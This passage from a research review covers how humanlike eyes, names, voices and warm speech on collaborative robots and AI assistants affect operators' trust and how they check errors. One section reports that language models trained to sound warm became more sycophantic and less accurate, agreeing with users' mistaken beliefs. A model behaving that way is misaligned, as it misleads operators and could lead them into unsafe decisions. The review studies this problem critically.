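| After the last block | 3.39 / 3.36 | 3.93 / 3.93 | 3.96 / 3.64 |

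Before the errors, the groups with cues did not gain more trust than the group without them, so there is no sign that useful eyes make people trust a robot more. After the errors, trust fell sharply in both groups that had seen them, by about 1.3 points in the eyes group and about 0.9 in the arrows group. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch did not test whether chance could explain this difference.

The ratings can't show whether trust ended up at the right level, because they were for "the system", which covers both the screen and the arm. The arm never went to the wrong place, so an operator with good specificity, in Lee and See's sense, would have doubted the eyes and kept trusting the arm. The longer looks at the arm suggest that many people did this.

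Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch also report that trust recovered fully, because ratings at the end did not differ significantly from those before the errors. With 14 people per group this is weak evidence, and the eyes group's ratings were still about 0.4 points lower in both studies. Full recovery may also be undesirable. By the end, participants had seen 18 correct cues since the last wrong one, but a display that was still wrong one time in ten would produce 18 correct cues in a row about 15% of the time. Where a wrong cue could lead to a crushed hand, the operator has good reason to stay wary until somebody has found the fault.

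### Decorative and functional eyes

Whether robot eyes are functional depends partly on the operator. In the 2025 experiment, the eyes indicated the arm's target almost every time, but they were little more than decoration for the many participants who did not use them. Besides connecting the eyes to the arm's software, a manufacturer therefore has to make them easy to read from where the operator stands, and someone must explain them. The eyes must also stay accurate when the arm changes course, for instance to avoid an obstacle.

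Eyes can also be functional for one task and decorative for another. Eyes that turn to a box of bricks show that the arm is about to pick it up, but not whether the bricks are the right colour. The participants in these experiments were not asked to check the robot's work for faults, so the results cannot show whether useful eyes make people check less carefully.

### Would an arrow do as well?

*Are there quantitative differences between eye-gaze and arrow cues?* (Chacon-Candia, Román-Caballero and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many experiments that used simple computer tasks and found that arrows shift attention as well as eyes do. When Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch pooled their two 2026 studies with a real robot, the eyes group had looked at the right square sooner (p = .006) and tapped it sooner (p = .044) than the arrows group before the errors, but neither difference was significant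 after them. The pooling was exploratory, and most of the direct comparisons between eyes and arrows within each study were not significant.

The eyes may have helped more than the arrows partly because people were more willing to use them. In the first study, ten of the 14 people in the eyes group said they used the cue often or always, compared with five of 14 in the arrows group. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suggest that eyes may also convey depth better, because people are used to reading arrows as left or right on a flat surface but can judge from a pair of eyes how far away someone is looking. Chacón-Candia, Lupiáñez and colleagues (2023), in *Eye-Gaze direction triggers a more specific attentional orienting compared to arrows*, also report that a gaze directs attention to a more precise spot than an arrow does, which would help when six targets lie close together.

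The stronger pull of eyes is a drawback when they look the wrong way. In a second experiment by Schmitz and colleagues, the target always appeared on the side opposite the cue. People learned to use this more reliably with arrows than with faces, which suggests that a gaze is harder to override. The robot experiments partly fit this. In the second 2026 study, wrong cues made people slower to look at the correct square afterwards if they had seen eyes, but not if they had seen arrows. But the eyes group had gained more from the cue beforehand, so it had more to lose.

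The other argument for arrows is that they should not suggest a mind. The online study partly supports this. People who saw a picture of Sawyer with one of the two robot-eye designs rated it 2.45 out of seven for seeming to have a mind, compared with 1.86 for a Sawyer with arrows. The other eye design did not differ significantly from arrows. In the three experiments with the real robot, ratings of how much it seemed to have a mind did not differ significantly between eyes, arrows and a blank screen, although with groups of 14, the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference. Removing the eyes would not stop people from seeing intentions in the machine. When describing the arm's path in the 2025 experiment, one participant thought the arm was "faking" a movement towards the wrong square, and others said it had decided at the last moment.

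There is therefore a modest case for using abstract eyes instead of arrows on a cobot that has to indicate one of several nearby places, and the concern that eyes suggest a mind is a weak reason to avoid them. However, an arrow on a screen may not be the best alternative to eyes. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt mention mobile robots that project arrows onto the ground. A cobot could similarly shine a light on the square it is about to reach, so that the operator wouldn't have to judge an angle and would keep looking at the table, where the arm will arrive.

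## Does giving a cobot a human name change how far workers trust it?

Anyone can give a cobot a name, whereas giving it eyes requires a screen. The robot called Tom had both, but three later experiments tested framing alone, and in all three the humanlike version was called Paul.

### One cobot, two descriptions

*How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots* (Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel, 2022) reports an online experiment with production workers who had never worked with a robot. Kopp's German doctoral dissertation, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing* (2022), gives the details. The analysis covers 145 workers with an average age of 47 and about 16 years of work experience.

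The workers imagined that a cobot was coming to their workplace and read a description of about 260 words. Some read about a cobot named Paul and others about the UR-5. The facts were much the same, as these translated examples show.

| | Paul | UR-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Needs one rest day a year to get fit again | Needs one day of maintenance a year |
| Speech | Cannot speak | Has no speech output |
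| Breakfast break | Does not come along, but waits like a good boy | Stays in standstill mode |
| Collisions | Paul would notice one at once and stop | The sensors would detect one at once and stop the UR-5 |
| Learning | Paul can learn and keeps developing | The programmed logic is self-learning and keeps developing |

A second, shorter text described the relationship between the workers and the cobot. In the cooperating version, the cobot would support workers where it was especially useful, and people were indispensable to the company. In the competing version, the cobot would take over tasks it did better than workers, its speed put them under pressure, and it was the indispensable one. Readers of the two versions therefore learned different things about the job, as well as encountering a different tone, whatever the cobot was called.

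Combining the two texts gave four groups. Before and after reading, everyone rated six statements expressing trust, such as "I can trust the robot", from one to seven. At the end they also rated, from one to five, how much they feared losing their job to the cobot in the long run.

| | People | Average rise in trust | Fear of losing job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, cooperating | 30 | 0.86 | 2.93 |
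| UR-5, cooperating | 27 | 0.24 | 2.33 |
| Paul, competing | 32 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| UR-5, competing | 29 | 0.63 | 2.86 |

When the cobot was there to cooperate, trust in Paul rose 0.62 points more than trust in the UR-5 (p = .023). When it was there to compete, trust in Paul rose less than trust in the UR-5, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .34). Kopp and colleagues conclude that a humanlike description raises initial trust only if workers see the cobot as a partner.

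The result depends partly on the workers who read that the UR-5 would support them, whose trust rose least of the four groups. Oddly, trust rose more among those who read that they would have to race the UR-5. Kopp suggests that people are not used to thinking of a machine as a partner, so the friendly text about a UR-5 seemed contradictory. But the difference between the two UR-5 groups was not significant, and if the 27 people in the first group happened to be unusually sceptical, that would have made Paul look good by comparison. Kopp calculated that the experiment needed 174 people to detect an effect of this size reliably, but the four groups had 118 in total.

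The wording of the questions may also have raised Paul's trust ratings. The questionnaire after the reading used the cobot's name, so one group rated whether Paul was trustworthy and another rated whether the UR-5 was. "Trustworthy" sounds like a judgement of character when applied to a person's name. A researcher could avoid this by asking every group about "the robot".

None of these workers saw the cobot do anything, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra trust in Paul was deserved.

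### Fear of replacement

Before the experiment, Kopp held interviews and workshops at companies that were considering cobots. Fear of losing one's job came up repeatedly. One manager said that when a cobot takes over somebody else's task, workers think it can perhaps do theirs too. Workers had also taken an investment meant to secure a site as a sign that the company was about to sell it. They trusted the cobot's safety but doubted its reliability and performance.

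So a worker can trust a cobot in one respect and not in another. Someone who expects a cobot to be accurate may dislike it more for that reason, because an accurate machine could more easily replace them. In the online experiment, workers who feared more for their jobs reported less trust (a correlation of −.31), although none of the trust statements mentioned jobs. A low trust rating on a factory floor may therefore reflect what workers think management is planning, and reveal little about how often they expect the machine to be wrong.

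Kopp and colleagues use the fear of being replaced to explain why Paul's advantage disappeared when the cobot was a competitor. They cite Granulo and colleagues (2019), who found that being replaced by another person threatens people's self-worth more than being replaced by a machine. If a humanlike cobot seems a little more like a person, losing a job to Paul should hurt more than losing it to a UR-5. But this stretches the original finding, because everyone in Kopp and colleagues' experiment faced replacement by a robot. Workers rated even Paul as more machinelike than humanlike, at −0.45 on a scale from −3 (machinelike) to +3 (humanlike), compared with −1.02 for the UR-5.

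The job ratings only partly fit the explanation. Workers who read about Paul were more afraid for their jobs in both versions, and the gap was larger when the cobot was there to cooperate, the version in which Paul gained the most trust. These gaps may be due to chance. If they are real, a name can make workers both more willing to trust a cobot and more worried about their jobs.

Individual reactions to Paul were just as mixed. One worker felt sorry for him because he had to miss breakfast, and would rather have fifty colleagues like Paul than one human. Another, who had read the cooperating text, wrote that the likeable description was meant to hide the plan to make people superfluous. If an employer intends to cut jobs, a friendlier name is unlikely to win over the second worker and will probably look like a trick once the cuts come.

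### Fifteen minutes with the real cobot

In *It's not Paul, it's a robot*, Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2023) had people work with a real robot arm. The participants were 80 students and recent graduates in Karlsruhe, with an average age of 24. They read slightly adapted texts about either Paul or the UR-5, then built three small gearboxes with the arm. The arm laid out the gears, prepared the lid with its screws, and held the parts at chest height so that the participant could tighten the screws with both hands. The study left out the text about cooperation and competition because students have no factory job to lose.

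The name made almost no difference to how human the cobot seemed, with average ratings of −1.08 for Paul and −1.17 for the UR-5. The paper's title comes from a participant who found it odd to humanise the machine because it was a robot, not Paul. Another participant would have preferred a name better suited to a robotic arm.

Kopp gives several possible reasons why the texts worked on factory workers and not on students. The students knew more about robots, and 28% had worked with one, so a short text was less likely to change their minds. They also knew they were about to encounter the cobot, so they may have paid less attention to a description of it. The experiment was also small, with only a 47% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among the workers. Kopp planned to collect more data, but the pandemic prevented it.

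Trust did not change significantly after participants read about the cobot, but it rose strongly in both groups after they worked with it for fifteen minutes. Over the whole session, trust rose somewhat more among participants whose cobot was called Paul than among those whose cobot had a model number, though the difference was not quite significant (p = .065). Both groups also tended to agree that the cobot was their colleague (3.8 out of five on average).

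The questionnaire measured distrust separately, with five statements including "The robot is misleading" and "I have to be careful around the robot". Distrust fell after the text, when trust had not changed, and fell again after the interaction. At the start, people who trusted the cobot more also tended to distrust it less (a correlation of −.50), but by the end this link had almost disappeared (−.14). Distrust was now associated with fears about jobs and isolation, and trust with feeling safe and finding the cobot useful. A company that asks its workers only whether they trust a cobot could therefore miss worries that remain after trust has risen.

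Less distrust is not always an improvement, however. One of the five statements is about being careful, and an operator should be careful around a moving arm. A participant who worked with the UR-5 wrote that people quickly lose their fear or caution around it. The participant considered this very positive, but it could be a safety risk.

In 12 of the 80 sessions, the cobot also malfunctioned in ways nobody had planned, badly enough that the experimenter had to step in. Kopp left these sessions out of the main analysis but reported them separately. These 12 people distrusted the cobot less after the interaction than before it, and their trust rose slightly, though not significantly. The group is too small to support firm conclusions, but the result is worrying because these people had the most reason to become more wary.

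The other 68 had seen three gearboxes go well, which is weak evidence of reliability. A cobot that fails on one gearbox in twenty will get through three without a fault about 86% of the time.

### A robot that seemed easier to understand

Roesler adapted the same descriptions for a laboratory experiment with a Panda, another single-armed robot. Some of the 51 participants read about a colleague named Paul, and the others read about a tool called PR-5, including some technical specifications. They then solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot pointed to the peg to take a disk from and then to the peg to put it on. Participants had the correct sequence on paper and were supposed to press a mock emergency button if the robot departed from it.

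The robot made no mistakes in the first three puzzles and one mistake in the next block. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust fell from 85 to 64 after the mistake, and perceived reliability fell from 94 to 66. Neither rating differed significantly between Paul and PR-5 at any point.

Both groups seem to have overreacted to the robot's mistake. A puzzle with four disks takes at least 15 moves, so the robot had given at least 45 correct instructions before its wrong one, a success rate of about 98%. If participants counted whole puzzles instead, they had still seen at least three good ones out of four, or 75%. An estimate of 66% is too low by either measure, unless participants took the first mistake as a sign of more to come. The human name had no measurable effect on this undertrust.

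The experiment cannot show whether the name affects error detection, because Roesler wanted every participant to notice the failure and the printed solution made it easy to spot. Factory operators rarely have the right answer to check the machine against.

Ratings of Paul and PR-5 differed on only one measure. After the failure, participants answered a longer questionnaire with separate scales for four aspects of trust. On the transparency scale, which included statements such as "The way the system works is clear to me," Paul scored 3.02 out of four and PR-5 scored 2.59 (p = .011). Yet both groups had worked with the same arm running the same program, and participants got no more information about it when it was called Paul.

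This is a fairly large difference, but the evidence for it is modest. Roesler ran out of time before reaching the planned sample size, and effects detected in small samples tend to be exaggerated. The result is only just significant after a strict correction for testing four scales, and it is not significant after one that also counts the tests of how the type of mistake affected them. Both manipulation checks also failed. Participants did not rate Paul as more humanlike than PR-5, and they did not find the supposedly understandable mistake easier to understand than the other one. Like Sawyer's eyes, the name may have had an effect without making the robot seem human, but then there is less support for the usual explanation that people fall back on what they know about humans.

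It is also unclear which group judged its own understanding more accurately. Paul's readers may have thought they understood more than they did. Or the specifications may have reminded PR-5's readers how little they knew about robots, which would make their view the more accurate one. A researcher would have to test understanding directly, for example by asking people what the robot can sense and what it would do if somebody moved a disk out of turn.

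### When a false sense of understanding leads to missed errors

People who wrongly believe they understand a machine can misplace their trust even when they trust it the right amount overall. Suppose a cobot inspects 100 boxes and makes five mistakes, four of them among the 20 boxes it inspects in poor light. Two operators both correctly estimate that it gets 95 in 100 right, and each has time to recheck 20 boxes. One knows that the cobot makes more mistakes in poor light, so she rechecks those boxes and can find four of the five mistakes. The other expects the cobot to get worse towards the end of the shift, as a tired person would, so he rechecks the last 20. If the poor light comes and goes at random, those boxes will contain one mistake on average.

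A rating of general trust would show both operators as perfectly calibrated, even though the second operator's trust lacks specificity in Lee and See's sense. So although Paul and PR-5 received similar trust ratings, operators may still check the wrong things if the name gives them a wrong idea of how the robot works.

The same could happen with physical safety. A person who notices a collision sees it coming, feels it and understands that somebody is hurt. A cobot's sensors register a force or a current above some threshold, and may not react to a light touch from a sharp tool. Workers may be more likely to ask what the cobot can detect after reading the sentence about the UR-5's sensors than after reading the one about Paul, which sounds complete. Kopp suggests that workers may trust a humanlike cobot more because they apply what they know about people to it, which makes its movements seem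 predictable and dangerous surprises less likely. If that is right, part of the extra trust in Paul comes from assuming that it will behave like a person, and that assumption could get somebody hurt.

Nobody has yet shown that a name leads operators to check the wrong boxes or put their hands in the wrong place. It can also be useful for workers to feel that they understand a machine, since they may avoid a baffling one or stop it unnecessarily. But that feeling helps prevent accidents only if their understanding is accurate, and a name doesn't make it more accurate.

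### Before and after the first encounter

Before workers have any experience of a cobot, almost any description seems to raise their trust. Across the four groups of factory workers, it rose by about half a point on average. Kopp and colleagues had 27 other workers read about just-in-time production instead, and their trust did not change significantly. The researchers think that reading about a cobot leads people to imagine working with it, which makes it less strange. Part of the rise may come from one of the six trust statements, "I know my way around the robot", which people will agree with more after reading a page about it. If agreement with that statement alone rose by three points, the average would rise by half a point.

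Nobody knows whether the name itself has a lasting effect. The 2023 experiment was designed to test this, but it found no effect among the students that could fade. The difference in transparency between Paul and PR-5 is the only one anyone has found after people worked with the robot, and they had worked with it for about half an hour. With experience, operators might overcome a general lack of trust faster than they correct a mistaken idea of how a cobot works. Every smooth handover gives them a reason to trust the arm more, but they find out that the camera works badly in poor light only when the light is poor and somebody notices the mistake.

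A test of this would need factory workers, a real cobot with a known error rate, and several weeks. It should also include a third description, with no human name, that tells workers how often the cobot is wrong and under what conditions. Workers with no experience appear to pay attention to a 260-word description of a new machine, which is long enough to tell them which boxes to check.

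## What do a humanlike voice and a warm manner of speaking do to trust?

A machine that talks can give workers information all day, whereas they read a description of a new machine only once. Speech suits jobs that keep the hands and eyes busy. In many warehouses, pickers hear through a headset which shelf to go to, then read a short number off the shelf aloud to confirm the location. A maintenance technician can ask a voice assistant for a torque setting without taking off greasy gloves. Neither task requires a friendly voice, and reading the number back catches a wrong shelf whatever the voice sounds like.

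A friendlier voice or manner might make operators trust the machine more. If a language model produces the machine's words, changing its manner can also affect how often the machine is right.

### Speech on the shop floor

Noise and ear defenders make speech difficult in a factory, but speech recognition can also fail in a quiet room. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people solve puzzles with Misty, a small mobile robot that held spoken conversations without human help. In five sessions, more than 60% of the exchanges broke down because the software could not make out what the person had said. In the other 24, nearly a quarter did. More than half of the participants were not native English speakers, and a factory whose workers have different first languages could expect similar trouble.

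Mishearing also creates errors that are hard to notice. If a technician asks about bolt fifteen and the assistant hears "fifty", the technician may get the correct torque for the wrong bolt. An assistant that repeats the bolt number in its answer gives the technician a chance to notice the mistake.

Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, tested spoken cues on an industrial cobot with 80 engineering students. In one task, the student and the cobot took turns adding blocks to a tower. In the other, they steered a ball together along a projected path, each controlling one direction. Some trials used spoken cues from the cobot, such as "Now it's your turn" or "Pull left", some used signals on a screen, and some used both. Other trials had no cues, and some of the ball trials had instructions projected onto the work surface.

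Students built the tower fastest with no cues at all, presumably because they could see whose turn it was. In the ball task, they were fastest with the projected instructions and rated them highest for trust and comfort. They gave higher trust ratings to speech combined with a screen than to either alone. Biton and colleagues give few figures, so it is hard to tell how large these differences were. Each cue also told students something about the task, so the experiment can't show whether people respond to a voice because it sounds human.

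The cobot also made planned errors, such as putting a block in the wrong place, and trust ratings fell afterwards. But Biton and colleagues did not report how many errors the students noticed or corrected. Heron and Lau did not measure error detection, so neither experiment shows whether a talking machine makes people miss more errors.

### An encouraging robot

Heron and Lau compared two versions of Misty that talked differently. The neutral version answered questions and checked in briefly after a silence. The responsive version also encouraged people, acknowledged their frustration and used words like "we" and "let's". Participants first identified a suspect among 24 faces by asking Misty yes-or-no questions, then used technical logs to work out where a missing robot was.

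Among the 24 people whose conversations worked, average trust on a scale for industrial robots was 67 out of 100 with the responsive version and 39 with the neutral one (p = .004). Accuracy on the puzzles was 66% with the responsive version and 60% with the neutral one, not a significant difference. The encouraging manner therefore greatly raised trust without clearly improving accuracy.

This looks like overtrust, but some of the extra trust may have been deserved, because the responsive version was also more useful. The researchers judged that it gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral version, and it made fewer unhelpful contributions. With 24 people, the study was also too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy. When Heron and Lau included the five failed sessions, the estimated rise in trust fell from 15 points to 7 and was no longer clearly different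 from zero.

The second puzzle could have been a better test. Misty could not see the logs and could only suggest general ways to interpret them, so some of its suggestions were probably wrong. Counting the bad suggestions people accepted from each version would have shown whether the encouraging manner made them less critical.

### A car called Iris

In the best-known early experiment on a talking machine, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) gave a self-driving car in a driving simulator a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) reports that people saw this car as more humanlike and trusted it more than a car without a voice.

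The person in the driver's seat of such a car has much the same job as an operator supervising a machine. Both have to watch for failures and step in before anyone gets hurt, and long periods without a fault make it tempting to stop watching.

The result applies less well to inspection. An inspector usually has time to examine a part and can send it back, while a driver may have only a second or two to react. Because a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, people may also trust the car more readily than they would on a road. Higher trust in Iris does not by itself show overtrust.

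It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the voice, because the car got its name, gender and voice together. The name Paul made little difference to people's trust in a robot arm once they had worked with it, so Iris's voice may have mattered more than the name. But this is only a guess, because a car and a robot arm are quite different.

### The same answer with and without a voice

Cohn and colleagues tested a voice on its own with 2,165 adults in the United States. Each person asked what looked like a language model 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but some people only read them, while others also heard them in a synthetic female voice. The introduction was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

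People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate (p < .001), even though the words were identical. The voice did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the system overall, or whether they said they would check an answer against other sources. People might still check less in practice, since intending to check is easier than checking. But these results don't support the concern that adding a voice makes people much less careful.

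The voice also made the system seem only slightly more human, by less than one point on a 25-point scale. People who gave higher scores on this scale found the system more trustworthy, and the link was strong. But the voice raised the humanlikeness score without changing overall trust, so a similar link in a company's staff survey would not show that making a machine more humanlike raises trust in it. Part of the link probably arises because the scale included a rating of competence, which people would expect in any system they trust.

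Saying "I" instead of "the system" had no consistent effect. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, again found that a voice made answers seem more accurate and that "I" had no general effect. The voice had a similar effect in all four generations of their 1,530 participants, although the youngest adults trusted the system least. The two papers used the same experimental design and may share participants, so the second may not be independent confirmation of the first.

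Cohn and colleagues (2024) also describe an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested more money in a system with a standard southern British accent than in one with a Liverpool or Birmingham accent, but only when the system gave them good returns. This suggests that the effect of a voice depends on how well the machine performs. An experiment in which the machine never fails may therefore poorly predict how operators will respond to the same voice after the machine has made a few bad parts.

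### How a machine expresses doubt

How a machine words its confidence can have a much larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", although the two phrases mean almost the same thing. A designer who chooses such phrases for their friendly tone could unintentionally change how often operators accept an answer.

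Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied whether expressions of doubt help people avoid mistakes. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI system, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, written in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other.

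| | Plain answers | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Said they used their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |

The first column shows automation bias. People gave the same answer as the AI 81% of the time, although the AI was right only half the time, and few did their own search. The group without the AI got more answers right and finished sooner.

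Expressing doubt in the first person raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. In a further analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though people still accepted too many. Impersonal wording had no significant effect on accuracy, but the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether the word "I" made the difference.

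People who saw the system express doubt in the first person were also less willing to use it in future (2.91 out of five, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for the impersonal wording). They did not find the system any more humanlike. A company that asked users which version they wanted to keep, and chose on that basis, would probably reject the one that helped people most.

Kim and colleagues assigned the doubt at random, so an answer that began with "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The doubt still helped because people had been relying on the system far too much. With a more reliable machine, random doubt would waste time. Suppose a machine gets 99 of 100 answers right and expresses doubt about 50 of them at random. An operator who checks those 50 will find the one wrong answer only half the time, so finding each error takes 100 checks on average.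 Doubt that appears mainly when the machine is likely to be wrong would be a functional cue, because the operator would know which answers to check.

Even accurate warnings could make people trust answers without warnings more. In the group with impersonal wording, people agreed with 70.9% of the answers that expressed doubt and 84.7% of those that didn't. The group that never saw any doubt agreed with 80.9%. Kim and colleagues did not test the difference between the last two figures, and it may be due to chance. But operators who get used to warnings could easily take the absence of one as a sign that an answer is safe.

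### Training a model to be warm

In the experiments by Cohn and Kim and their colleagues, the wording around the answers varied but the answers stayed the same. A real language model generates a new answer each time, and training it to speak differently can also change the content of its answers.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models. They told GPT-4o, one of the five, to make a chatbot's 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations with people warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned each model, continuing its training on this small set of rewritten replies, and compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

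The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 on the medical questions. Most models will confirm that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" to one, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research (2026).

The models also became more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users who were wrong. The warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when the user's message included a mistaken belief, and 11.9 points more when the message expressed sadness but no mistaken belief.

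Many operators will tell a maintenance assistant what they think is wrong with a machine, though few will tell it that they are sad. An operator might write, "The bearing is probably just hot from the last run. Is it safe to restart?" An assistant that tends to agree will approve more unsafe restarts. It will also make the operator more confident in a wrong diagnosis, because the reply sounds like a second opinion.

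Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. Shorter replies explained little of it. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that relied on the standard tests could therefore miss the increase in errors.

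The most important check was to train some models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. If fine-tuning itself had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have made more errors too. Instead, they made about as many as the original models or fewer, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), ran this check on two models, and the published version added GPT-4o.

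### Warmth or retraining?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They argue that a proper comparison needs models trained on the replies in their original tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and fine-tuned three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the three models, on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

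| | Before retraining | Retrained on original replies | Retrained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Retraining reduced accuracy by about the same amount with or without warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between training on long conversations and testing on single questions.

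This is a strong objection, but the cold models are evidence against it, because they learned from the same kind of conversations and stayed accurate. Model size may explain the different results. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold check on larger models, while Shi and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and roughly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any retraining of this kind, while larger ones may lose it mainly when the new style is warm. The cold style may also have improved accuracy, hiding some damage from the retraining. Training larger models on the unchanged replies would help settle the question.

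The reply provides less evidence about sycophancy, the effect that matters most when an operator has already formed an opinion. On the sycophancy test that Shi and colleagues used, the three models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time before any retraining. Warm training could not lower those scores much further, so the test was unlikely to detect the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

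Shi and colleagues also found some evidence against using a warm tone everywhere. They retrained the same three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version used a warm tone throughout, and another varied the tone, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones where the user was likely to be wrong, and warm ones for emotional support. With the warm version, the models kept most of their accuracy on factual questions. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three scored lower than they had before retraining and lower than they did with the varied version.

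Most employers will make a model friendly by giving it instructions rather than retraining it, and the effects of instructions are harder to predict. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such instructions also raised error rates, though less consistently than training did. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a warm instruction reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised a small Llama model's score on mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may be less affected, but an employer can't assume so without testing the model on the questions its own workers ask.

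### When the persona changes the error rate

An operator's trust can become misplaced without changing, if the machine becomes less reliable. Suppose a maintenance assistant gets 90% of answers right and the operator knows this. The employer then gives it a warmer persona, and its error rate rises by 7.4 percentage points, the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The operator still expects 90% of answers to be right, but only about 83% now are, so the operator overtrusts the assistant.

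If the warm manner also makes the operator check less, the two effects multiply. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions, and the operator checks half the answers and finds every error in that half. With the original persona, 100 answers are wrong and the operator acts on 50 of them. The last row assumes the warm persona reduces checking from 50% of answers to 40%.

| | Wrong answers | Share checked | Wrong answers acted on |
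|---|---|---|---|
| Original persona | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Operator checks less, model unchanged | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| Model makes more errors, operator unchanged | 174 | 50% | 87 |
| Both | 174 | 40% | 104 |

The drop in checking is hypothetical, since no one has measured how much a warm persona reduces checking at work. But it shows how testing the operator and the model separately can give false reassurance. An experiment with scripted answers would find ten extra errors, and a test of the model alone would find 37 if the employer assumed that checking stayed the same. Together, the two changes add 54, more than doubling the number of wrong answers that the operator acts on.

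*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how models write, recommends that any test of a change in persona also measure factual accuracy and agreement with false beliefs, in the field where people will use the model. For a maintenance assistant, that means giving the old and new versions the same real fault reports, including some in which the worker has suggested the wrong cause. The employer would also need to have operators work with both versions and count how many wrong answers the operators act on.

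## Why do humanlike features help social robots more than industrial ones?

Much of the case for giving cobots faces comes from research on social robots, where people usually respond well to humanlike features. The cobot experiments found small, mixed or slightly negative effects on trust. The difference may come from the kind of work cobots do, from how researchers have studied it, or both.

### What the pooled studies found

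Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch gathered the evidence in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021). A meta-analysis combines many experiments on similar questions. Because the experiments use different scales, researchers first convert each result into an effect size. This is often the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. If people rate a humanlike robot at 70 and a plain one at 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the effect size is 0.5, which is medium by convention. The researchers then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to more precise experiments, which are usually larger.

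Pooling experiments helps because small ones are imprecise. With 44 people in two equal groups, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.6 in either direction, so a medium effect can easily look like no effect or a very large one. Combining five such experiments reduces the margin to less than 0.3. But the average can mislead when the effect differs between settings. Suppose the true effect is 0.8 in classrooms and zero in factories, and three quarters of the data come from classrooms. The pooled effect is then 0.6, which is too low for classrooms and too high for factories.

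The three researchers searched more than 4,800 articles and kept 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants and 187 effect sizes. According to TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021), the university's summary of the work, humanlike features on average improved people's perceptions, attitudes, feelings and behaviour towards robots. *Talking body*, a later paper on humanlike voices and bodies, describes both the overall effect and the effect on trust as medium. However, only social robots showed consistently positive effects, and the results were more mixed when people and robots had to complete a task together.

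The researchers found no evidence that humanlike features made robots seem safer or improved performance on joint tasks, the outcomes that matter most when someone works beside a moving robot arm. People can find a robot more likeable or intelligent without working any better with it. The medium effect on trust is an average over many kinds of robot, so it is less useful to a cobot manufacturer than it seems.

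### Pictures and real robots

Some experiments on humanlike features put people in a room with a robot, and others only show them a picture. In *Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research* (2023), a follow-up on social robots, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found that the picture experiments overstate the features' effect on people's opinions and understate their effect on behaviour.

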